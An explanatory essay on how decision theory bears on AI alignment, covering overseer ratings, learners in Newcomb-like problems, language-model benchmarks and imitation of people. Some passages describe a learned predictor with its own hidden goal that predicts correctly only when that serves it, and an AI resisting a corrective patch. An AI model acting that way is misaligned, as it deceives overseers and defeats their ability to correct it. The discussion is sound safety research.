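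Real overseers will often fall between always looking in the box and never looking. Suppose the agent can't tell in advance whether ours will look. If she is evidential and the agent is causal, the agent takes one box unless she looks more than about 99.9% of the time. If she is causal and the agent is evidential, it takes one box unless she looks less than about 0.1% of the time. The agent takes one box at almost any rate of looking because one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead in the evidential calculation and only $1,000 behind in the causal one. A designer who wants the agent to take both boxes would therefore need both the overseer and the agent to be causal. Oesterheld's more general advice is to make the two theories match if the overseer will look at the world as well as the action.

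### What this does to the scoring of actions

If the idealised person scores only the action, Oesterheld's result supports Christiano's rule of maximising the expected score, E[U′(a)]. The AI would behave the same way under causal or evidential decision theory, so its designers wouldn't have to choose between them. Oesterheld reads one of Christiano's comments as saying that this is crucial to the idea and that the overseer must not see what the action led to.

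But idealised reflection is meant to include good information, so suppose the judge knows what is in the closed box. They will score taking one box at either $1,000,000 or $0, and taking both at $1,000 more. The AI doesn't know which pair of scores is correct, so it has to average over the possibilities. It can use either a fixed probability that the box is full or the probability given the action it is considering, and these lead to different choices, just as they do when the AI is playing for money. So replacing U with U′ has moved the disagreement from "do(a)" to the E in front of the formula.

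To avoid this, the judge would have to know a great deal about ethics, decision theory and how the world works, but nothing about the situation that the AI didn't know when it acted. Christiano proposed something similar for the AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge, where Hugh could rate the action by what the AI knew. But he also lets the hypothetical Hugh use hindsight, which makes Hugh's ratings more accurate and can mean that the AI's own decision theory governs its choices again.

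If designers want to leave decision theory to the overseers, Oesterheld recommends that overseers give their ratings before they make new observations. He admits that without hindsight the ratings would be less accurate and the agent might learn more slowly. For example, an overseer who sees that a drug caused birth defects can rate it far better than one who has to guess its effects.

Oesterheld's model excludes another exception by assuming that the AI's action is not evidence about how the judge calculates ratings. This could be false if the AI and the judge think alike, for example because the AI learned to reason from the judge's writing. Suppose the judge gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge favours taking one box. A causal AI takes one box, for an expected score of 0.6. But an evidential AI might also believe that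 it and the judge agree 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. It then expects a score of 0.9 whether it takes one box or both, so the judge's opinion gives it no reason to prefer either. This is probably a smaller problem than hindsight, since only a strong correlation has much effect, but such a correlation is plausible for an AI that closely models its judge.

### Systems that learn from reward

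Oesterheld assumes that the agent follows a known decision theory, but leaves open which theory, if any, describes real systems. Many of these use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. Such a program doesn't need to be given a decision theory. If the reward depends only on the action, a competent learner will find the action the overseer rates highest, so the overseer's decision theory still determines what the program does. If the reward depends on results, it is less obvious what the program will learn.

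*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. It focuses on cases where people react to the learner's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action, as well as to what it does on a given occasion. For example, people have bullied cautious self-driving cars. If a car is tested by picking a careful or aggressive style at random each day, careful driving might look excellent because other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Once drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them.

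In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the open box contains 5. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the closed box with probability x. On average, the learner gets:

- on rounds when it takes one box: 10x
- on rounds when it takes both: 10x + 5
- over all rounds: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

A learner that always takes one box makes 10 a round, and one that always takes both makes 5. But however often a learner takes one box, it makes 5 more on average in the rounds when it takes both. A learner that usually takes one box will sometimes try both, find the closed box full anyway and get 15. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor fills the closed box less often, and the learner ends up making 5 a round instead of 10.

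Bell and colleagues describe the general pattern with a term from philosophy, calling a policy ratifiable if, when an agent is following it, no other action would yield more reward than the ones it prescribes. They prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it keeps trying every action, ends up nearly always taking those with the highest estimated reward, and has accurate estimates once its policy settles. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting might settle on one box, but only because it no longer finds out what taking both would yield.

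Sometimes the ratifiable policy is also the best one. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he expects the traveller to choose. Picking a city at random with equal chances is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best can't settle on this policy, because whichever city it favours, the other starts to look better. A learner that starts out choosing more randomly and reduces the randomness slowly enough can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated one in a variant where going to Aleppo is less bad, and it reliably learned to go there two thirds of the time, the best policy in that variant.

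A learner can also get stuck on a ratifiable policy that is far from the best. Suppose it plays a game with someone who uses the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable because, if the other player sticks to *b*, the learner gets 1 for choosing *b* and nothing for choosing *a*.

Other learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues designed a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. They prove that one common kind of learner almost certainly never converges in this game, because whenever it gets close to that policy, the rewards push it away. A more natural example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who chooses each move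 as often as the learner does. Always playing rock would produce only draws, the best possible result. But a learner that always plays rock soon discovers that paper wins, then that scissors beats paper, and it keeps losing 10s. In their simulations the learners kept cycling through the moves, each cycle taking longer than the last, though they couldn't prove that this goes on forever.

Kosoy seems to claim the opposite about Newcomb's problem. Commenting on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), she argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm that faces the problem repeatedly will learn to take one box, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". She thinks people wrongly assume that an agent can get its model of the world first and a decision theory afterwards. A real agent has to learn that the predictor is reliable, and it does this by learning that money appears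 in the closed box when it takes only that box. It will treat this as causation, whether or not a physicist would.

The two claims are about different predictors. If the predictor foresees the learner's choice on each round, even with some errors, then taking one box pays more on average, and the learner notices. Bell and colleagues agree that this is an ordinary learning problem. But their predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, so it can't tell on which rounds the learner will experiment. They think this is more realistic for AI, since others can work out a program's probabilities from its code even when its individual choices are hard to predict. Kosoy accepted in the same discussion that a predictor who responds to probabilities makes the problem harder. She also said that if the predictor only analyses the source code and ignores what the learner does, the learner will end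 up taking both boxes.

Predictors who go by past behaviour are probably the most common in real life. Kosoy expects a learner facing such a predictor to take one box, because it can discover that a long record of one-boxing gets the box filled. To do so, the learner must consider later rounds, which the learner in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb's problem does not do. Abram Demski, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that the learner must also care enough about those rounds. If it doesn't expect to meet another predictor for a long time, or ever, it has little reason to protect its reputation.

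So the same learning program can take one box with one predictor and two with another. Its designers can't work out its decision theory from the learning rule alone, because its behaviour also depends on who predicted it during training and how.

Learning from results can also lead to the mistakes of evidential decision theory. Suppose an AI keeps receiving letters like the one in Soares and Fallenstein's story about a possible scandal, where paying is evidence that there is no scandal but doesn't prevent one. Among the times it gets a letter, a simple learner loses less when it pays than when it refuses, so it learns to pay. It doesn't learn that it would hardly ever get a letter if it always refused. Kosoy admitted that standard reinforcement learning guarantees little in cases like this. She believed that a learner could solve them if it used hypotheses that describe only part of the world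 and followed the one that guaranteed the best result. The hypothesis "scandals are equally likely whatever I do" guarantees a learner that refuses an average loss of only $0.6 million, which is better than anything "paying prevents scandals" guarantees.

Kosoy was less optimistic about counterfactual mugging, in which the AI pays $100 because of what the predictor would have done if a coin had landed the other way. A learner can't find out from experience what would have happened in that case. She suggested letting the learner commit to paying before the toss, so that it could observe the benefit. When Demski worried that the learner would make stupid commitments before it knew much about the world, she replied that the commitments would have to expire.

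### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

The most widely used AI systems today are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about Newcomb's problem. Companies then train them further with reinforcement learning. In 2024 Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of questions to test what such models understand about Newcomb-like problems and which decision theory they favour. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. Guessing would get 40% of them right, and its creators think the highest achievable score is at or close to 100% because a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no agreed answers.

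The 2024 study found that models with more general ability, and those that did better on the capability questions, were more likely to favour taking one box. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, with more capable models leaning more towards evidential decision theory.

One possible explanation is that better reasoners see that the evidential answer is right. Another is that models find evidential reasoning easier. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, used an algorithm to generate many variants of Newcomb-like problems and reports that models scored 93.8% on evidential questions but only 48.7% on causal ones. If a model can't reliably work out what causal decision theory recommends, its evidential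 answers don't show that it has rejected that theory.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, gives another reason for caution. All seven models in the test took one box. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the closed box might contain $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, this should change an evidential reasoner's mind:

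- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $991
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010

Only two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. Grok did this calculation, got roughly these numbers and still took one box. None of the main theories recommends taking $991 over $1,010, so this looks more like a model repeating the well-known answer to a well-known puzzle than the sign of principle the tester thought it might be. With a perfect predictor, one box would still be the better choice by the evidential calculation, so the models that stuck to one box without calculating may have been answering that version.

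Scores on attitude questions can mislead too. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, Emery Cooper went through the answers that didn't fully match evidential decision theory. In 16 cases the question was confounded, meaning that someone could give the "causal" answer without agreeing with causal decision theory. In one case, an assistant notices that a program will produce an AI that behaves more as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as a causal answer, but the model may just have thought that a warning wasn't obligatory.

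Even with perfect questions, a model's answers would differ from its behaviour, and Oesterheld's result helps to explain why. When someone rates a model's answer to Newcomb's problem during training, there is no real box to check, so they can only rate the answer, and the model learns to give the answer its raters like. If the same model later learns to run a business, and its reward is the money it makes, it may learn to act on a different decision theory from the one it recommends in conversation. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (a 2025 post) also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons, and that different wording might change what it does.

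Kundu and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but less as similarity rose further, and never at 100%.

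This is better evidence than asking models which theory they prefer, but the choices also depended on details that shouldn't matter to a consistent decision theorist. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described how different the players were instead of how similar. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The experiments were also short text games with nothing real at stake.

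Training can also change a model's attitudes, as *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) shows. The researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 2 and the player who cooperated loses 1. For each version of the game, they generated 16 attempts, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than the group's average. Suppose half of the attempts cooperate:

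- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages (7 − 8) / 15 = −0.07.
- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and averages (16 + 0) / 15 = 1.07.

The training therefore reinforces defection until every attempt defects and gets 0, although each would have got 1 if they had all cooperated. The same thing happens to Bell and colleagues' learner in Newcomb's problem. It keeps finding that departing from its usual policy earns more reward, so it departs more often and loses the policy that made those gains possible.

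The effect extended beyond the games to Kimi's stated views. When the researchers asked Kimi which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose causal decision theory after the training as before. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. In 20 attempts before the training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it said so in 18 of 20.

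The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and that further training might easily reverse the change. But companies may do far more training in which models interact with each other, and the researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be there. The effect would matter most if a company used such a model as an overseer that rates another AI's actions without seeing the results, because that AI would then behave according to whatever decision theory the overseer had learned.

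## Whether a person can be imitated without a theory of planning

An AI that follows a person's judgement has to predict it, because the AI can't ask the person about every choice and can't consult an idealised person at all. Christiano's side treats this as an ordinary learning problem. Soares thought it might still require a decision theory, because people make plans, and a program that predicts a planner may have to plan as well. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, reported his argument online in 2016, and she, Christiano and others tried to work out whether it was right.

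### Predicting a planner by planning

A program that could predict fairly well what a person will do over the next two weeks would probably work out what the person is trying to achieve, find a good way to achieve it, and predict that the person will do that. Chess players often predict a strong opponent's move this way, by looking for the best one. The program could in principle simulate the physics of the person's brain instead, but that would take far too much computation.

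In that case, the program's predictions depend on how well it plans, and it needs some rule for choosing between plans. Soares concluded that people can't be confident in such a program unless they understand how it plans. Anyone who tries to define correct planning soon faces questions in decision theory.

Taylor gave another reason to think that the program has to plan. People choose what to think about. Someone with a hard maths question guesses which approach might work, tries it, looks at the result and guesses again. A program that predicts their answer probably has to break the question into pieces, and if it picks unhelpful pieces, it will waste most of its computation. She thought this was clear if the program is predicting a person who thinks for two weeks, but less clear if the person thinks for a minute, when recognising familiar patterns might be enough.

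One of her examples was a person writing a paper on decision theory. Suppose this person will spend months on Newcomb's problem and end up defending one-boxing. A program that plans by causal decision theory might predict the person's lunches and train journeys perfectly. But if it predicts the person's conclusion by working out its own answer to the problem, it will expect the person to defend two-boxing.

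The program doesn't have to make this mistake. A philosopher who accepts causal decision theory can easily predict what a colleague who accepts evidential decision theory will say, because the philosopher can apply the colleague's theory without believing it. So the program's own theory matters less than whether it can represent the theory of the person it imitates. This is much harder if that person is going to invent a new theory, as Christiano's idealised person may have to.

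### Learning to plan without a theory

One participant in the discussion saw no reason why people should be different from anything else that programs learn to predict. Nobody thinks an AI needs a hand-built faculty for weather to learn to forecast it. Human planning runs on a network of neurons, so an artificial network can presumably learn it too.

Taylor had asked Soares about a similar comparison with computer vision. Soares thought vision was easier because a network can recognise an object in a fixed number of steps, without a long chain of thought, and because people also see with something like a neural network. Mistakes in vision are also less dangerous, since planning towards the wrong goal is usually worse than mistaking a dog for a cat.

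Taylor accepted that very good weather forecasts might need a little planning, such as deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region in detail. But she thought people already knew how to build this in, by training a network to choose which simulations to run and rewarding it when a simulation made the forecast more accurate. She doubted that anything so simple would work for predicting a person who does original research for more than an hour or so.

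She soon agreed that a system could learn to plan well without anyone understanding how it does so. Later progress supports this. Companies have trained language models to work through long problems step by step, largely by rewarding correct answers, without needing a theory of planning first.

Taylor's remaining claim was that people need to understand planning to train a *safe* predictor. She thought that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but that one that was only somewhat accurate could be dangerous. For example, a program might be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out what people want. Suppose it learns to predict how a hospital director cuts costs. The director's plans always keep patients safe, but the program has learned only that they save money, which is enough to predict them. Someone then asks what the director would do after thinking about the problem for fifty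 years. The program produces a very effective plan for saving money that would kill many patients. A program that was bad at planning would have produced a useless plan, which people would probably have ignored.

In a more extreme case, the learned program has its own goal and predicts correctly only while doing so serves that goal.

Yudkowsky had a similar worry about Christiano's claim that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He thought an AI might learn that a person approves of whatever maximises expected utility, but get her values or her way of evaluating actions slightly wrong. It might then predict that she would approve of something that kills her. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction. They therefore disagreed about how hard it would be for the AI to notice the mistake, which Christiano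 thought would be fairly easy.

A reader pointed out that it also matters what the AI does with its predictions. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one action in a million. An AI that imitates the person, by doing what she would probably do, will rarely come across such an action. An approval-directed agent that searches a billion actions for the one she would rate highest will come across about a thousand, and may rank some of them at the top. So the same predictor could be safe in an imitator and dangerous in an approval-directed agent.

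Christiano thought Soares's side was mostly right about prediction. A proposal that "just" needs a good predictor of people doesn't make the problem much easier, because building that predictor may be as dangerous as building any other powerful AI. If the planning emerges from training, nobody will understand how it works. But he didn't think it followed that people should study decision theory, partly because he expected that an AI that defers to people could replace a bad theory later.

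### Whether a bad theory would show up

Suppose training produces a model, X, that represents the person as following causal decision theory, when she actually takes one box in problems like Newcomb's. A participant in the discussion pointed out that there should be a closely related model, X′, that differs from X only in having a better decision theory. X′ predicts her better, so the system will switch to it once it has seen some examples on which the two models differ.

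This could happen quickly. Suppose X gives a probability of 5% to her taking one box and X′ gives 95%. Each time she takes one box, the odds move towards X′ by a factor of 19. Even if the system starts out favouring X by 1,000 to 1, three observations are enough to reverse this:

19 × 19 × 19 / 1,000 = 6.9

The system's odds are now about 7 to 1 in favour of X′. But if it never sees how she handles a Newcomb-like problem, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of X, however much else it learns about her. Such problems are rare in ordinary life. If they make up one in 1,000 of her choices, a test on 300 choices picked at random has a 74% chance of including none (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74), so X would probably pass.

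The designers can fix this by asking her about Newcomb-like problems on purpose. They have to know enough decision theory to write the questions, but she supplies the answers. This is much less than the complete theory MIRI wanted. But these questions don't help with kinds of problem nobody has thought of, and Yudkowsky's main worry about blackmail was that there could be many more dangers like it.

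The system also has to find X′. If predictors can differ in 20 yes-or-no ways, one of which is the choice of decision theory, there are 2²⁰ possible predictors, a little over a million. A system that only picks the best complete predictor may need all of them available, while one that can correct a single fault at a time has to consider only 20 changes. One participant in the discussion therefore preferred a guarantee that the system will correct any predictable bias, but said the simpler method might also work if the 20 features were neatly separate.

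Another reply was that a wrong decision theory is a very mild failure, and that designers who can't cope with a predictor that makes this honest mistake have no hope of coping with one that is trying to deceive them. This seems a good reason to work on malicious predictors first, but it doesn't show that the work will also fix honest mistakes. A check for signs of deception might find nothing wrong with X, which isn't trying to deceive anyone. And the mistake is mild only if nobody exploits it. A blackmailer who learned that an AI expected its overseer to give in to threats could extort a lot of money.

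### What anyone can test

Taylor had a different reason for preferring predictions of people to other ways of giving an AI a goal. Designers can compare several predictors with what people actually do and keep the good ones, but they can't find out by experiment which of several candidate definitions of a paperclip inside an AI's picture of the world is right. Soares agreed that this was an advantage. He thought goals based on predicting people would probably be the best choice for the first very powerful AI systems, though he was less pessimistic than Taylor about the alternatives.

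She made the same point against Kosoy's plan to have an AI infer a person's utility function from her behaviour. No feedback would reveal that the method was slightly wrong, so its designers would more or less have to solve cognitive science, including the right decision theory, on the first attempt. A short-term predictor, by contrast, can be somewhat wrong at first and improve.

Kosoy thought this was too pessimistic. Kosoy argued that if we met friendly aliens, thousands of brilliant people studying them for generations would probably come to understand the aliens' values, and that an AI should be able to do the same. Kosoy also suggested a partial test of the inferred utility function, in which we describe some simple situations mathematically and check whether the function ranks them sensibly. But Kosoy admitted that this leaves a lot of room for error in complicated situations, which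 include nearly all the ones that matter.

Most of the advantage that Taylor described disappears when the person is idealised, because nobody can check what she would conclude after a thousand years of thought. By contrast, X and X′ differ on questions that someone could ask her next week.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose a model predicts each day of someone's thinking so well that there is only a 0.1% chance of an important mistake on any given day. The chance of no such mistake is then:

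- over 1,000 days: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%
- over ten years: 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ = 2.6%

This may be too pessimistic, because people recover from many of their own mistakes and a good model of a person might too. But a mistake that changes what the person thinks about next could redirect the rest of the reflection.

The best reply is that a long reflection consists of short steps. If the designers can test a model on single days, perhaps they can trust a long chain of days. Taylor similarly described Christiano's idea of approving an AI's internal steps as an attempt to build systems that plan in ways people understand. Testing single days helps as long as each later day resembles the tested ones. After five hundred years in a virtual room, a person might have habits and concepts that no living person has, and tests on living people don't show how the model would handle a day that late in the reflection.

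### Learning a person from brain recordings

A more recent proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* by Cole Wyeth (2025), is meant to make the learner's task easier. Wyeth starts from the observation that an emulation of someone, run from a brain scan, would probably care at least a little about the original person. He thinks emulation may be close to the only way to build an AI that is smarter than someone and still shares their values. Nobody can make such a scan yet, so he wants a program to learn the emulation gradually by watching the person.

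The usual way to imitate someone is to record what they do in many situations and train a network to predict it. Yudkowsky has warned that the network may not resemble the person at all. He compares it to an alien actress, who must be smarter than the person she is playing in order to predict what that person will do.

Wyeth explains this by comparing the computation needed to behave like a person with the computation needed to predict her. To behave like her, a program can run one simulation of her and do whatever the simulation does. To predict her, it needs the probability of each thing she might do, and estimating these may take many runs. If it needs 1,000 examples of how she behaves in a situation that comes up in only one run out of 10,000, it will need about 10 million runs. Training may therefore favour a program that finds clever shortcuts instead of simulating her, and that program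 might behave quite differently from her in a new situation.

If the data the program already has completely determines someone's behaviour, one run is enough, and prediction takes no more computation than simulation. Wyeth therefore wants to give the program detailed recordings of the person's brain and body along with her actions, because her brain activity just before she acts leaves much less to predict.

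But this makes the task too easy, because the program could learn to read off a decision she has already made. So as training goes on, the designers use brain recordings taken longer and longer before she acts. They might start with a fraction of a second, then move to a minute, then an hour. To keep predicting well, the program has to do more and more of the thinking itself.

Wyeth insists that the program should start from scratch, because a large existing model might already be smarter than the person in some ways. A program that starts out knowing nothing probably won't be much smarter than she is when training ends, even if the other precautions don't quite work.

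The biggest obstacle Wyeth names is the outside world. To screen it off, the designers have to give the program enough information about the person that it never has to predict anything else. Suppose the recording is an hour old and somebody phoned her half an hour ago. To predict what she does now, the program has to predict the call, so it starts to learn about her friends, their reasons for phoning and eventually everything that affects them. It would then be a model of the world as well as of her. Wyeth thinks the program has to learn in a very carefully constructed environment, and he doesn't know how hard this would be to arrange.

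His two requirements also partly conflict. The older the recording is, the more time there is for something outside to affect her. The designers could record everything she sees and hears and give that to the program too, or they could keep her somewhere very quiet. The second solution is similar to the virtual room in Christiano's 2012 proposal, but it would be a bad idea to train an AI only on people in quiet rooms if it will have to predict them anywhere else.

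Wyeth works on decision theory for agents that reason about themselves, and says that problems of this kind come up in several places in his plan. Still, he concludes that decision theory is "a little less like a hard bottleneck" than he might have hoped. He thinks the main difficulty is understanding how neural networks generalise, meaning how they behave in situations that differ from their training. This is harder than usual here because the person being imitated also learns, so the program has to learn new things the way she would.

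This is a fairly strong point for Christiano's side, since it comes from someone with good reason to find decision theory important. But it replaces one unsolved problem with another, which is how to get an imitation to generalise well. Wei Dai, who also questioned the plan's view of human values, was sceptical because generalisation has been a notorious problem for machine learning and he hadn't heard of much progress. Wyeth replied that networks were quickly getting better at it and that people were starting to understand why. He also hoped to ensure that an imitation that generalised badly would lose its abilities along with its good values. Such a program would be like the bad planner in the hospital example, whose plans people would ignore.

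### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who study the theory of learning agents, have argued that imitation learning probably would not cause human extinction. With Neel Nanda, they also proved a guarantee for an unusually cautious imitator. Their proof assumes nothing about which theory of planning is correct.

The imitator has a long list of models of the person, each of which assigns a probability to every action she might take next. As the imitator watches her, it becomes more confident in the models that predict well and drops the ones that have become implausible. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any remaining model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act instead.

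Suppose only X and X′ remain, and the next choice is Newcomb's problem.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 95% |
| X′ | 95% | 5% |
| Imitator | 5% | 5% |

The imitator asks her 90% of the time. Her answer gives it the evidence to choose between X and X′, so it gets the right example without the designers having to think of it beforehand. If both models had given the same probabilities, it would have had no reason to ask.

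Cohen and his colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely if the person had acted the whole time, there is a limit on how likely it can be when the imitator acts. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The result holds even if the world never resets, so that a single mistake could have permanent effects.

They have to assume that one of the models on the list correctly describes how the person behaves. Taylor raised the same condition about the person writing a paper, since a program can't learn that person's decision theory if none of its models contains it. In practice, a list long enough to be sure of including a correct model of a real person would take far too much computation to use, and a neural network doesn't keep an explicit list. Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large networks is not safe by default, and notes that Cohen and others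 were more pessimistic about generalisation in a later paper.

The guarantee also depends on how the person would behave. If she would probably give in to a blackmailer, the theorem doesn't show that the imitator is unlikely to do the same.

When the person being imitated is idealised, the most troublesome assumption is that somebody is available to answer the imitator's questions. The imitator is safe early on, when it knows very little, because it can hand difficult choices to the person it imitates. If it is imitating a version of her who has reflected for a thousand years, it will probably be most uncertain about conclusions that nobody has reached yet, and the living person can tell it only what she thinks today.

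## Whether a wrong decision theory can be corrected later

An AI that learns from what people think today will pick up some of their mistakes, possibly including a bad decision theory. Christiano finds this acceptable as long as people can correct the AI later. In the 2016 discussion of Soares's views on prediction, he called this a central advantage of AIs that follow people's judgement and said that nobody had given a strong response to it.

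Many decision theories are reflectively consistent, meaning that someone who uses the theory to choose which theory to follow will choose the same one again. An AI that starts with a wrong theory of this kind has no reason of its own to give it up. If the AI simply pursues a goal, its designers therefore have to give it either the right theory at the start or some way of handling its doubts that nobody has invented yet. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has this goal-pursuing kind of AI in mind. The AI Christiano has in mind would end up with the right theory because it defers to people. It might use a wrong one for a while, but it would switch once people found a better one and wanted it to switch.

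Because so many decision theories are reflectively consistent, an AI's approval of its own theory is poor evidence that the theory is right.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Although causal decision theory fails the test, Soares and Fallenstein explain why an AI that started with it probably wouldn't soon replace it with something better. They imagine an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy. Both versions will then inherit the change and get 2 instead of 1. Causal decision theory recommends the rewrite because it causes a better outcome.

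Suppose the agent misses this chance and gets another just after it is copied. A rewrite would now change only one of the two programs. Each copy treats the other's decision as fixed, so it sees nothing to gain by becoming a cooperator and keeps its old theory. Both defect and get 1. The copies have the same preferences the agent had before the copying, but each thinks it can affect less.

A causal agent that foresees its later self making choices it now judges to be bad will want to prevent them. So it rewrites itself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best as judged at the moment of the rewrite. People who work on logical decision theories call the result "Son of CDT" (CDT is causal decision theory).

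Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes how such an agent plays Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., before facing a perfect predictor. If the predictor reads its code at 8 a.m., the agent can cause the closed box to be full by writing a program that takes only that box. This program earns $1,000,000, while one that takes both boxes earns $1,000.

But the predictor may have read the old code at 6 a.m. and used it to predict what program the agent would write at 7 and what that program would choose. A causal agent then believes it can no longer affect what is in the closed box, so it expects a program that takes both boxes to earn $1,000 more. It therefore writes a program that takes one box if the predictor read its code after 7 a.m. and both if the predictor read it earlier. A perfect predictor that read the code at 6 foresees this and leaves the closed box empty.

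| | Predictor read the code before the rewrite | Predictor read the code after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent that rewrites itself | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Programs that always take one box end up richer, so some people have objected that the causal agent should write one. But the agent can't act on this, because at 7 a.m. it thinks that leaving out the exception would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

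After the rewrite, the agent is satisfied with its theory. Arbital notes that any programs it goes on to write will all treat 7 a.m. on that day as special. So Christiano's premise also applies to causal decision theory, because an AI that starts with it will become an agent that is still wrong in some cases and no longer wants to change.

This needn't trouble philosophers who defend causal decision theory, since they already accept that a rational person might train herself to take one box. Many people say something similar about utilitarianism, which might advise against constantly calculating everyone's happiness because it takes too long and puts others off. But a designer has to decide what to build, and the AI with the exception in its program will lose $999,000 whether or not its choice counts as rational.

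### Retro Blackmail

The same weakness lets someone take money from an AI that has a chance to protect itself. In Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's new version of their story about the researcher with the computer virus, the researcher has the AI's original code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. As before, the virus, if released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. To find out, the researcher uses the original code to predict whether the AI will rewrite itself and what it will do afterwards.

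The AI considers a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. Under causal decision theory, it reasons like this:

1. The researcher is predicting what a copy of my original code would do, and nothing I do now affects that copy.
2. If the copy would install the patch, the researcher will leave me alone, so it doesn't matter whether I install it.
3. If the copy wouldn't install the patch, the researcher will release the virus. I will then lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it.
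4. So the patch can only hurt me.

The AI rejects the patch. The copy reasons exactly the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the AI had treated its own decision and the copy's as one, it would have installed the patch and lost nothing.

The AI might even pay to avoid the patch. If it assigns probability r to the copy turning the patch down, it expects the patch to cost r × $50 million. An AI certain that the copy would turn the patch down would pay $49 million to keep the patch off its system. It would then also pay the researcher, losing $149 million in total.

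Offering the patch before the researcher got the code wouldn't help, because a causal AI regards its original code as something its later choices can't affect from the moment it first runs. Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential decision theory is unstable in a similar way. They conclude that intelligent systems have good reason to get better at whatever they are already trying to do, but won't by default correct a mistake in how they judge their options.

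### What outside correction can fix

This is a good argument against leaving the AI to fix itself, but Christiano wants people to fix it. The AI in Retro Blackmail cares about money, while his AI cares about what its overseers would approve of. If they want it to install the patch, even an AI that uses causal decision theory can tell that installing it will get a higher rating than refusing. The overseers can make a correction the AI would never have made itself, because they don't have to convince it that the correction is a good idea by its own theory.

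An exception follows from Oesterheld's work on overseers who look at results. If the overseers only rate the AI at the end of the year by how much money it has left, it will resist the patch for the same reason as before. To avoid this, they have to rate the decision to install the patch.

Correction can also help before it happens. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher gains $100 million if the AI pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. If q is the probability that the AI will pay, the researcher expects to gain

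q × $100 million − (1 − q) × $150 million

which is positive only if q is above 60%. So the threat isn't worth making if the researcher thinks there is at least a 40% chance that people will have corrected the AI by then. The cautious researcher in the story would need even less discouragement.

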